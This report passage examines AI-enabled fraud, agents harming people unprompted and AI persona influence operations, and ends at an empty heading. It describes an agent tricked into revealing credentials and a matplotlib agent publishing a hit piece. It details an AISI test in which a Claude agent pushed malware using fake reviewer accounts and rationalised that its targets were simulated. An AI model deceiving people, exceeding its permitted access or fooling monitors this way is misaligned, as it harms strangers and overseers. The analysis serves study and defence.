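Crime statistics cover fraud committed with any company's AI models, but they don't separate fraud run by AI from other fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) summarises about a million complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. According to PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams*, it was the first IC3 annual report to count AI-related complaints separately, so there are no earlier counts to compare with.

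| Type of complaint, 2025 | All complaints | Mentioning AI | All losses | Losses in complaints mentioning AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 1,008,597 | 22,364 (2.2%) | $20.9 billion | $893 million (4.3%) |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 (6.0%) | $8.6 billion | $632 million (7.3%) |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 (0.5%) | $3.0 billion | $30 million (1.0%) |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 (2.7%) | $929 million | $19 million (2.0%) |
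| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 (0.4%) | $216 million | $10 million (4.8%) |

The "AI Related" label means only that the complaint refers to AI. The count must miss many cases, because the victim of a well-written email usually cannot tell whether AI wrote it. In one operation in 2025, the FBI contacted 3,780 victims of cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% had not even known that it was a scam.

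The label could also include frauds that did not use AI. Someone who lost money in a fake "AI trading" scheme would presumably mention AI, whether or not the fraudsters used it. Investment fraud makes up 71% of the AI-related losses, so such reports could inflate the total considerably. Even a correct label would not distinguish a fraud run entirely by an agent from one in which a person used AI to clone a voice.

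Phishing complaints to the FBI fell from 298,878 in 2023 to 191,561 in 2025, while reported losses rose from $18.7 million to $215.8 million. The average loss per complaint rose from $63 to $1,127. Fewer but better-targeted emails could explain this pattern, and AI makes such emails cheaper to produce. A few very large thefts could also explain it, as could people no longer reporting obvious spam. The FBI also assigns each complaint only one crime type, so it may count a phishing email that leads to a fraudulent company payment as business email compromise.

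The Consumer Federation of America estimates that Americans lost $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is also about seven times the FBI's total. The federation appears to have scaled up the FBI's figures, in which case its larger estimate of AI-enabled fraud has the same labeling problem.

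Europol and Interpol describe the trend but do not measure it. Europol says criminals are using generative AI to tailor scams and automate fraud at greater speed and scale, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*. Interpol makes the stronger claim that AI agents can conduct an entire fraud, according to the Irish Examiner's *Interpol* article. However, the steps Interpol lists closely match the extortion case in Anthropic's 2025 report, including the "visually alarming" ransom demands, so its claim may rest on the same evidence.

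### How providers respond, and what they cannot see

Anthropic uses automated classifiers and human investigators to look for misuse. When they find an operation, the company bans the accounts, updates its detection systems with what it has learned, and often shares information with authorities and other companies. Its newer models also block some prohibited requests as they arrive.

In one case from the 2025 report, automated checks banned two of four accounts that a North Korean group had just created, before anyone typed a prompt. The group gave up on the other two. It had used internet addresses that Google and a security company had already published, which is a good argument for sharing such information.

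The dating apps were harder to detect because the fraud was visible only in the pattern across many accounts. After banning the accounts, Anthropic gave Apple and Google details of the apps and notified the other AI companies whose models the studio had used. Companies need to cooperate in such cases because each may see only part of the operation.

A person whose account is banned can return through another one. The studio bought its access through resellers, who rotate through large numbers of accounts. The lone political activist spent a month using access keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the activity appeared to come from those customers. In a case unrelated to fraud, the operator of a banned platform returned within days.

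Attackers can avoid this monitoring by running open-weight models privately. A provider can watch for misuse because every request passes through its computers, but someone who runs a downloaded model sends the provider nothing and has no account to ban. The phishing software at TU Braunschweig worked this way, so an AI company would have had no sign of a real attack like it. Anthropic found a similar limit when it banned a consultant who had used Claude to build a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The finished system used local models, so the ban had no effect on it.

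Mishcon de Reya infers that Anthropic's data probably understate what the most capable attackers do, because those attackers may choose open-weight models to avoid detection. That is plausible, but GTG-20006 was highly capable and used Claude anyway. Presumably some attackers accept the risk of a ban to use a better model, though they will have less reason to as open-weight models improve.

Other defences work even when nobody knows which model an attacker used. In 2025, an FBI team asked banks to freeze transfers in 3,900 cases and stopped $679 million of the $1.16 billion at stake. Freezing transfers only helps victims who notice the fraud quickly, and few people would in the middle of a long romance scam.

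### When the agent is the victim

Attackers can deceive agents too. A Russian-speaking criminal group, GTG-50020, planted instructions in an AI company's automated testing system, which then revealed the credentials it held, including access keys for several providers' models. The group used those keys to continue its attacks and tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. The group wanted access to an unreleased Claude model but never got it.

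Tricking an agent into giving away keys is very close to ordinary phishing. An agent may read far more messages than an employee does, and it may hold keys to several services at once. The simplest protection is to give each agent only the access its task requires, which limits the keys it can give away.

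## Two incidents in which agents deceived or attacked people without being told to

In the phishing experiments and the criminal campaigns, people decided to deceive someone and used agents to do it. In two incidents in 2026, agents acted against strangers while carrying out tasks that were not supposed to harm anyone. Both incidents involved code offered to an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. Maintainers, many of them volunteers, review the proposed changes and decide which to accept.

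### A rejected contribution to matplotlib

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a popular Python library for drawing charts. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recounts that in February 2026 an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small speed improvement to the library on GitHub, where matplotlib's developers share their code. The account belonged to MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw, a newly released scaffold that people can install on their own machines. Shambaugh closed the proposal, and the agent replied with a link to its blog, where it had published an attack of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice.

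In his series of posts *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for the refusal. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, to limit the burden on its volunteers, who were already receiving a huge amount of AI-generated code, according to PC Gamer. He had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than he would have spent making the change himself. The maintainers later decided that the improvement wasn't worth accepting from anyone.

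About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. This is only his impression, but it suggests that the post persuaded some readers who had seen only the agent's account. The news site Ars Technica then ran a story with quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to Shambaugh. It withdrew the story and its reporter apologised. Shambaugh points out that the usual checks worked on Ars Technica because readers knew whom to blame, but when he wrote that, nobody had yet said the agent was theirs.

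### How much the operator directed

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh's blog, the Shamblog, published parts of the statement. The operator had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. It had its own accounts, managed its own schedule of reminders, and had instructions to blog often about its work. The operator mostly sent replies of five to ten words. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually told it to respond without asking first.

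The operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before it went online. One sentence of the statement reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but from the context a "not" is almost certainly missing, and Shambaugh reads it that way. After complaints about the post, the operator told the agent only to act more professionally, then left it running for six days without explaining why.

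OpenClaw agents read a "soul" file that describes their personality. This agent's file described it as a programming god and included instructions to hold strong opinions, not to back down when it was right, and not to be an asshole. None of this resembles the elaborate tricks that people use to get around a model's safety training. The agent may have written some of its own instructions, because OpenClaw's default file includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite it, and the operator doesn't know when the line about not backing down appeared.

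Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that its operator ordered or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a person wrote it while posing as an AI. His best evidence against the last possibility is an activity record on the Shamblog. The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. Its research and long posts appeared faster than a person could have produced them by hand.

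The record is much less useful for deciding between the first two possibilities, because the operator could have sent a one-line order at any time and no outsider has seen the private messages. According to comments from the agent's account, guidance came only after the incident, but the same comments include the claim that the agent deployed itself, so they are poor evidence. The agent's later apology and the absence of further attacks fit badly with an operator who wanted to cause trouble. Shambaugh's 75% seems reasonable, but it leaves a one-in-four chance that a person used the agent for ordinary harassment.

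Shambaugh thinks that whether the operator wanted the attack matters less than people suppose, since either way personal attacks have become easy to produce and hard to trace. That is true for the victims, but the distinction matters more for prevention. Safer default settings might stop an agent from attacking someone unprompted, but would do little to stop an operator who wanted an attack.

### Invented reviewers in a British security test

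The second incident is much better documented because the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was recording everything the agents did. AISI tests how well advanced models can carry out cyberattacks. In July 2026 it challenged seven models to find a protected piece of data on two simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of the 122 runs, agents took actions on the live internet that went beyond the test.

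In the worst case, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge by permitted means. It then noticed that a machine in the test network was contacting GitHub, according to *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026). The agent looked for the project that it took to be the source of the machine's software. It picked a project whose developers had nothing to do with the test and offered them a change containing malicious code. This is called a supply-chain attack, because a project that accepts such code may pass it on to everyone who installs the software.

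According to Willison's summary of AISI's technical report, the agent then emailed both of the project's maintainers under invented names and opened a second GitHub account to pose as an independent reviewer. When a member of the public warned that the change contained malware, the agent used the first account to deny it and the second to claim to have checked the code and found nothing wrong. It then used the first account to thank the second for its independent verification. In its written reasoning, the agent planned to post the second account's comment a few minutes after the first so that the two would not look coordinated. This plan is strong evidence of deception, since the delay had no purpose except to mislead readers.

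The Record contrasts this case with two others disclosed in the previous three weeks, in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real systems during tests. Those agents exploited technical weaknesses, while this one relied mainly on deceiving people.

### Counting the actions

AISI catalogued 19 unsanctioned actions.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
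| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 19 |

AISI says that the 19 actions "were not separate incidents" and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort to get its code accepted. The emails, the second account and the denials were all part of that effort. The figures therefore don't show that agents misbehave 19 times in every 122 attempts.

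The runs were not fully independent. Several shared faulty instructions, and one agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts and files. Later agents found and used them. The behaviour occurred in nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the margin of error would be from about 11% to 35%. But a run in which an agent picked up an earlier agent's accounts is partly a continuation of the earlier run, so the count of nine overstates how often the behaviour began by itself.

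The contrast between models is harder to dismiss, because Mythos 5 accounted for 35% of the runs but 89% of the actions. Ability could explain part of the difference, since a weaker model might never get far enough to attempt such a plan.

### Why it happened

AISI attributes the behaviour partly to persistence. When one route to their goal failed, the agents tried others, including some that depended on deceiving people. The task was hard, and in a number of runs a mistake in the instructions made it look impossible to solve within the rules. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards breaking rules, but says this does not fully explain the behaviour, because some agents went out of bounds even with correct instructions.

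AISI had also given the agents internet access, so that they could download tools as a real attacker would, and had switched off the filters that the models' developers use to block cyberattacks. The agents had not been "explicitly told what they were prohibited from doing on the internet", according to the technical report, as quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons. AISI had not thought such instructions necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as people intend.

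An explicit prohibition might have helped, but the matplotlib case is a reason not to rely on one. That agent's soul file had a rule against nastiness, and the agent published the attack anyway. The rule was vague and conflicted with others that encouraged fighting, so a clear ban on contacting outsiders would probably work better.

In August, AISI could not say how far the agent had treated its targets as real people. To find out, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation for the institute, in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the test. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but other companies' models gave similar results.

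These results weaken the most innocent explanation, that the model mistook real people for simulated ones. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic blames "motivated reasoning" and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task, both of which it says it had described in earlier models' documentation. That makes the behaviour less surprising than AISI's word "novel" suggests. However, a model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to why it acts, and a simulated rerun can't fully reproduce what happened on the live internet. Järviniemi and colleagues conclude that invalid justifications could make agents harder to monitor. For example, a monitor that reads "these people are simulated" might let the attack continue.

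Constantin reports that newer Anthropic models began the same attack far less often in replays. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because of better training or because the newer models recognised that they were being tested. If they recognised the test, the improvement might not carry over to real work.

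### What stopped the attack, and what AISI changed

A maintainer refused the malicious code. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment built for the purpose, so it did no damage, although the agent briefly had access to that environment, according to Willison's summary. AISI found no real-world harm, but admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, through human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

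The activity began on 25 July, but the institute's monitoring did not catch it until the morning of 28 July, when a general security alert picked up data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. They reviewed all 122 runs, which contained more than 212,000 messages by The Record's count, and worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and to notify the people it had contacted.

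AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring and revised how it designs tests, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). It then resumed most of its testing. The controls on internet access look like the most dependable of these changes, because they don't require anyone to notice a problem in time. AISI already used such controls in all its other evaluations, so their absence here is harder to excuse. Willison was surprised that the agents had run without any network restrictions, and found the result "entirely unsurprising".

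On 4 August AISI said that it intended to work with METR on an independent review, but METR does not appear to have published one by late October. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concerns the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), also from METR, assesses a company document rather than this incident. So far, the detailed accounts come from the body that ran the test and the company that built the model. Both have been fairly blunt about their own failings, with Anthropic calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment", but each has an interest in how people divide the blame.

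### Who is responsible

Experts interviewed for Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* disagreed about how to describe the July incident. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, said that an AI system asked to hack will hack, and that talk of "going rogue" can hide the human decisions behind it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, stressed that the agents repeatedly took routes their operators had not authorised. He sees it as a bad sign that companies with billions of dollars at stake still can't train agents not to do this.

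Both have a point, though Mitchell's description leaves out that the agent did something AISI hadn't requested. AISI had asked for an attack on a simulated network, and the agent posed as a reviewer to fool a volunteer. AISI is responsible for giving the agent internet access and failing to monitor it, and Anthropic is responsible for a model that behaved this way once it had the chance. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, identified the lack of monitoring as the failure common to this and other recent incidents. He added that people create agents and give them their tasks, so people have to answer for what the agents do.

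In the matplotlib case, the operator seems the obvious person to hold responsible. Even if the statement is entirely true, the operator gave an agent a combative personality and a blog, told it not to ask before responding, and kept it running after it attacked someone. The reasoning behind the Air Canada chatbot ruling could apply, but unlike the airline, this operator remains anonymous. EU law assigns duties to an AI system's provider and deployer, but a hobbyist may not count as a deployer because the term covers only professional use.

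The companies behind the models were also badly placed to intervene because the operator switched between several providers. As with the dating apps, no single company could see everything that was happening. Shambaugh wants rules that make operators liable and let people trace an agent to its owner, which would require some form of agent identifier.

### Agents in ordinary use

AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside testing, and the public can't buy the models in the configuration it tested. The July incident is therefore little guide to how often an office assistant with its normal safeguards would deceive someone. But it shows that a capable model can keep up a deception for many hours without being told to deceive, which matters for any organisation that gives an agent broad access and a difficult goal.

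The matplotlib incident happened in ordinary use, with software that anyone could install and a fairly tame configuration. But it is one case, and nobody knows how many similar agents were contributing code without attacking anyone. The attack was also much cruder than the deception in July. The agent published a rant under its own name, so the target could answer it, and he did so the same day.

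Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the largest search for comparable behaviour. The company scanned about 481 million transcripts, drawn largely from tests and training, and found four cases in which Claude had broken into real systems, but nothing else as serious. AISI's incident was not part of this search. Four in 481 million understates the rate among agents that could have attacked a stranger, because an agent needs an internet connection to do so, and the first stage of the scan picked out only 9.2 million transcripts as possibly having one. An earlier, smaller search had missed one of the four cases. These figures don't measure what agents do for customers.

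People who run agents can reduce the risk by requiring approval for certain actions. If the matplotlib agent had needed permission to publish, its operator would have had a chance to read the attack first. That might not have prevented the attack, since the operator usually told the agent to respond however it wanted.

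## AI personas, misinformation and the appearance of public agreement

In the British test, an agent used a second account to vouch for its first, faking agreement between two people. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that someone could soon fake agreement among thousands. Their article appeared in *Science* in January, and its 22 authors include specialists in social networks, psychology and computer science.

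A crowd of invented people can mislead without saying anything false about the topic, because the audience thinks real people are speaking. Most worries about misinformation are instead about people believing false statements.

### From copy-and-paste bots to swarms

A traditional botnet is a set of fake accounts that post or share the same message many times, usually on a fixed schedule. The repetition makes the message look popular, so a platform's ranking system may show it to more people. Repetition also makes the botnet easier to detect, because hundreds of strangers rarely write the same sentence in the same minute.

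Schroeder and colleagues define an AI swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and work towards shared goals while varying what they write. By their definition, the agents also adjust to people's responses in real time, need little human oversight, and can operate on several platforms.

Suppose a town is deciding whether to build flats on a car park, and the company that runs the car park wants to stop the plan. A botnet could post "Save our car park" 500 times. A swarm of AI personas could instead pose as a nurse who parks there before early shifts, a shopkeeper worried about deliveries, and a young father who starts out in favour of the flats and slowly changes his mind. All three would have spent months chatting in the town's online groups about football and school meals. If the shopkeeper's argument drew more sympathy than the nurse's, other personas could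 repeat it the same afternoon.

Schroeder and colleagues expect such agents to map who talks to whom, identify important communities and adopt each one's slang and concerns. The agents might not need many followers, because political mobilisation often begins at the edges of a social network. With enough feedback, a swarm could run millions of small tests and spread whichever wording worked best. It could also stay in a community for years, which the researchers think might gradually change the community's norms and vocabulary.

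### Why agreement can persuade without a false post

People treat other people's opinions as evidence, and usually they are right to. Suppose residents judge local plans correctly 60% of the time, and a newcomer has no idea whether the flats are a good plan. If one resident opposes the flats, the odds that the plan is bad rise from even to 1.5 to 1 (60 ÷ 40). If ten residents reach that view independently, the odds rise to 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1, a probability of 98%. But if the company invented all ten, the odds should stay even, because it would have written the same posts however good the plan was.

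The newcomer's only mistake was to think that the ten opinions were independent. In practice the effect would be much smaller, since real neighbours influence one another and most people discount what strangers say online. Still, fact-checkers can't do much about it, because nobody can check a statement like "I'd miss that car park".

Schroeder and colleagues relate this to the "wisdom of crowds", the tendency of many people's pooled judgments to be more accurate than an expert's. This happens only if people judge independently. They add that people who are deceived may repeat the view themselves, so that real people join the fake personas in spreading it.

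They also warn that thousands of personas could abuse a journalist or a politician in a way that looked spontaneous. Exposing a swarm might not undo the damage, because people who learn that many accounts are fake may stop trusting the real ones, and some operators would welcome that. Users might also retreat into private groups, or listen only to celebrities and verified accounts.

### What the article documents and what it predicts

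Schroeder and colleagues call these routes to harm "conditional claims", which are most likely to come true on platforms that reward engagement over authenticity. Most of the article's claims are conditional.

The documented evidence is fairly limited. Deepfakes appeared in the 2024 election campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. In a laboratory study, conversations with a language model changed people's firmly held beliefs. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network copies its articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect the text and train chatbots on it.

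None of these examples is a swarm of coordinated AI personas. A deepfake doesn't require coordinated personas, and persuading someone in a laboratory is different from infiltrating a community. The Pravda network is evidence of an attempt to influence chatbots, but the article doesn't measure how well the attempt has worked. The article says the leap from human-driven to AI-driven influence operations "is underway", but its evidence supports only the weaker claim that propagandists have started to use AI. The fleets of personas, the constant testing and the slow change in norms are forecasts, as is the most extreme scenario, in which manufactured doubts about courts and election officials lead people to accept a postponed election.

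### The Reddit experiment

A team at the University of Zurich secretly ran the closest thing to a field test of AI personas on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People there post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, even partly, the poster awards it a "delta".

Between November 2024 and March 2025, the team had AI-powered accounts reply to 1,061 posts. According to *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), their summary of early results, software removed posts that needed knowledge of recent events and randomly assigned the rest to three conditions. In the generic condition, language models saw only the post. In the personalised condition, they also received the author's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the author's posting history. In the third, the team used a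 model trained on comments that had earned deltas, so that its replies would match the community's style. The software wrote 16 drafts for each post, another model chose the best in a knockout tournament, and a researcher checked the winner before it went online.

| Replies | Share earning a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalised | 18% | 13–25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| AI, community style | 9% | 5–14% |
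| Human baseline | 3% | 2–3% |

The team concluded that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. The personalised replies also did better than 98% of the forum's experts, meaning users who had already earned many deltas.

The comparison between AI and humans is weaker than it looks, because the team randomised only the AI conditions. The human rate includes everyone who replied directly to a post, even people who quickly wrote a single sentence, so an ordinary comment is being compared with the best of 16 drafts. The comparison with experts partly addresses this problem, but people, unlike the software, chose which posts to answer.

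Missing data are a bigger concern. The team dropped 583 of the 1,061 posts (55%) because they had since been deleted. If people who felt persuaded were less likely to delete their posts, the remaining sample would overstate how persuasive the AI was. The published rates imply about 70 deltas from the 478 remaining posts, assuming groups of similar size. Even if none of the deleted posts would have earned a delta, the overall rate would be about 6.6%, more than twice the human baseline. So the AI replies probably beat the average comment, though perhaps by less than the published rates suggest.

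The news site The Decoder reports different totals, 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Its higher comment count presumably includes follow-up replies. About half of those deltas must have come from posts that the analysis excluded, or from several awards in one discussion.

Personalising the AI replies made almost no difference here, whereas personalisation nearly doubled the click rate in the phishing experiment at TU Braunschweig. Replies in the community's own style did about half as well as the others. That counts a little against the idea that swarms will gain influence by imitating each community, although the three AI conditions did not use the same models.

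Some of the AI's success may have come from lying about its identity. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, the accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Because an honest commenter can't choose whichever life story best suits the argument, the experiment is a poor test of whether AI argues better than people do. It is more relevant to what a dishonest operator could achieve.

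The summary also reports that no user ever suspected AI, and suggests that AI botnets could "seamlessly blend into online communities". However, Reddit's automatic spam filters eventually shadowbanned 21 of the team's 34 accounts, according to a copy of 404 Media's reporting posted on the site Administrata. A shadowban hides an account's posts from other users without notifying its owner.

The forum's users had not agreed to take part, and its rules forbid bots. The team argued that people may behave differently when they know they are being studied, which is true, and that the university's ethics committee had approved the work. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had once studied persuasion using an offline copy of the forum. That method harms nobody, but it can't show whether the person who wrote a post would have changed their mind. Even so, wanting realistic data hardly justifies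 posing as a rape survivor to win an argument with somebody who came to the forum in good faith.

The university at first stood by its approval and gave the lead researcher a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit's chief lawyer then called the experiment "improper and highly unethical" and raised the possibility of legal action. The university said it was investigating and that the results would not be published, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Secrecy therefore also deprived the study of much of its scientific value, since other researchers can't check a result that exists only as a short summary.

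### How far real operations have spread

Anthropic's September 2026 report on GTG-20006 and the dating apps also covers nine influence operations. It rates most of them on the Breakout Scale, which runs from One (content confined to one community on one platform) to Six.

| Who ran the operation | What they used Claude for | Category |
|---|---|---|
| A marketer in Kenya | Batches of 50 posts posing as grassroots opinion | One |
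| A French advertising agency | Articles for about 70 invented news sites | Two |
| A Turkish technology company | A platform with about 1,000 fake accounts, aimed at Malaysia | Two |
| An Iranian opposition movement in exile | Impersonating an activist, inventing spokespeople | Two |
| Iranian state-aligned bodies | Campaign plans, personas, translated propaganda | Three |
| One man or woman in Bangladesh | Invented news for video streams | Three |
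| An operator linked to UAE officials | Messaging for about 300 fake accounts, ghost-written UN testimony | Three |
| A Russian operator in the Central African Republic | Radio scripts and news stories | Four |
| Russian state-media staff | Articles and broadcast captions | Not rated |

The French agency's campaign shows that a large volume of content can achieve little. The agency published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages under the names of invented journalists, and more than 250 fake accounts on X commented on them, but Anthropic found little sign that real people engaged with most of the articles. The agency took different political sides in different places, which suggests that it was working for paying clients. Its network was easy to recognise once someone looked, because on one day in September 2025 its sites published nearly identical articles within three minutes of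 each other, a synchrony that an AI swarm would be expected to avoid.

The Central African operation spread further because it had a radio station. A Russian-speaking operator in Bangui used Claude to write pro-Russian and anti-French material, which Radio Lengo Songo broadcast every day as local journalism. Telegram channels and local news outlets then passed it on. Investigators had earlier reported that the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, founded the station in 2017, years before language models could write such material.

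The exiled Iranian movement came closest to meeting the definition of a swarm. Its members shared an AI agent that kept long-term memory files and could keep producing content without a person directing each session. They had it study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, copy his style and hold live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently didn't know they were talking to an AI. But a committee approved content, and Anthropic couldn't confirm how much genuine engagement the movement's accounts attracted.

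These ratings measure where content travelled rather than how many people it persuaded. The Bangladeshi operation is in Category Three because its videos appeared on three platforms, though Anthropic found no evidence that they reached a wider audience. Anthropic cannot track an operation once its content leaves Claude. It also banned some of the nine operations before they could build an audience, which may partly explain the low reach.

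OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes one Russian and one Iranian campaign. Ahmed's *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026) reports that the Iranian operators invented seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories under their names in small and medium-sized news outlets. Some legitimate outlets published them. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), OpenAI found that attempts to plant stories in established media seemed to reach more people than fake social media accounts did.

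The Russian campaign set up a supposed research centre in Latin America. OpenAI put the campaign in Category Five, the highest rating of any operation it has disrupted, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). But the operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors. Antoniuk (2026) explains in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published work was original research by local employees who did not know they were working for Russians.

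OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a Chinese campaign in which invented personas did worse. Its operators posed as Americans and Chinese immigrants, partly to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The campaign achieved "basically nothing", according to the headline of PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026).

### The 2026 American midterms

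According to *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026), officials and researchers feared three weeks before the 3 November elections that foreign governments would use AI to plan large campaigns, but it wasn't clear that any were doing so. Coverage since the vote has concentrated on fake videos, advertisements and chatbots, and nobody appears to have reported a swarm of AI personas. This is mildly reassuring, but a month is a short time for an investigation, and a successful swarm would be hard to notice.

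The best-documented foreign attempt was a video that an account on X posted on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. The video, which was probably AI-generated, falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of misconduct. It had more than 850,000 views in a day before X suspended the account, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. Researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group. The next morning, Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the accusation to people who asked about it.

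That was too fast for the falsehood to have entered the models through retraining, so the chatbots presumably found it by searching the web when almost nothing else had been written on the subject. This route is quicker than the one Schroeder and colleagues describe for the Pravda network, and a company can close it more easily, for example by having its chatbot warn users when a claim rests on few sources.

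Talarico won, so the worst outcome, a late fake deciding the race, did not happen. The video may still have lost him votes, although many of the 850,000 views could have come from outside Texas or from other bots.

American campaigns used AI openly. They spent $187 million promoting AI-generated advertisements, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and 90% of the ads came from groups affiliated with the Republicans, according to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026). The ratio is so large because they spent little in 2024, at most about $62,000 by this calculation. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reports disappointing results after heavy Republican losses. Those losses are weak evidence about the ads, because a party can lose for many reasons even if its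 ads help a little. Advertisements also differ from AI personas posing as ordinary people, because viewers know that somebody is trying to persuade them.

### The sceptics' case

Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, who study news and misinformation, are among the researchers who think fears about AI misinformation are exaggerated. They argue that falsehoods were already plentiful and easy to produce before language models existed. Most people see few of them because they get their news from familiar sources, and the minority who consume a lot tend to seek out stories that suit what they already believe. On this view, making falsehoods easier to produce has little effect because too few people are willing to read and believe them.

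Distribution is the other limit, since anyone can write an article but few people can put it in front of a large audience. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake American accounts on Twitter in 2016, but research that Schroeder and colleagues themselves cite found that 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and that the content had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. The French agency's unread articles suggest that AI has not removed this limit. Where recent operations did reach people, they mostly used channels that already had an audience, such as a radio station or a real newspaper.

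Schroeder and colleagues reply that the Russian operation depended on human workers, who are expensive, slow and unable to test many approaches, and that AI can overcome those limits. They add that the operation also aimed to spread distrust, which a study of opinions and turnout may miss. The first point isn't very convincing by itself. If a small group of users saw most of the content, the main constraint was probably the operation's limited reach, and cheaper writing would not have extended it.

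A better reply is that a persona inside an existing community can reach that community's audience, so we can infer little about such personas from evidence about unread websites. In the Reddit experiment, the Zurich team's accounts had no newspaper or radio station behind them. They found readers by answering people who had asked for a conversation, and collected more than 10,000 points of "karma", Reddit's measure of reputation. People may have little appetite for fake news and still want somebody to talk to, as the dating apps showed on a much larger scale.

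AI may also be changing how information reaches people, as the chatbots' answers about Talarico suggest. How much this matters depends on how many people ask chatbots about elections. *What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) cites a Pew survey which found that only 8% of American adults had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. The survey probably understates exposure, because Google's AI Overview also reaches people who have only typed a search.

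The sceptics make the stronger case about the operations known so far, but their evidence is weaker on swarms because it comes mostly from campaigns that broadcast to strangers. The disagreement is largely about whether ten invented people who seem to agree can persuade someone more than one good argument does. The Reddit experiment can't answer that because it tested individual replies, not several accounts agreeing with each other. Researchers could test it ethically by putting consenting volunteers on a simulated platform, telling them beforehand that some accounts might be artificial, and varying how many accounts agreed.

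### Looking for improbable coordination

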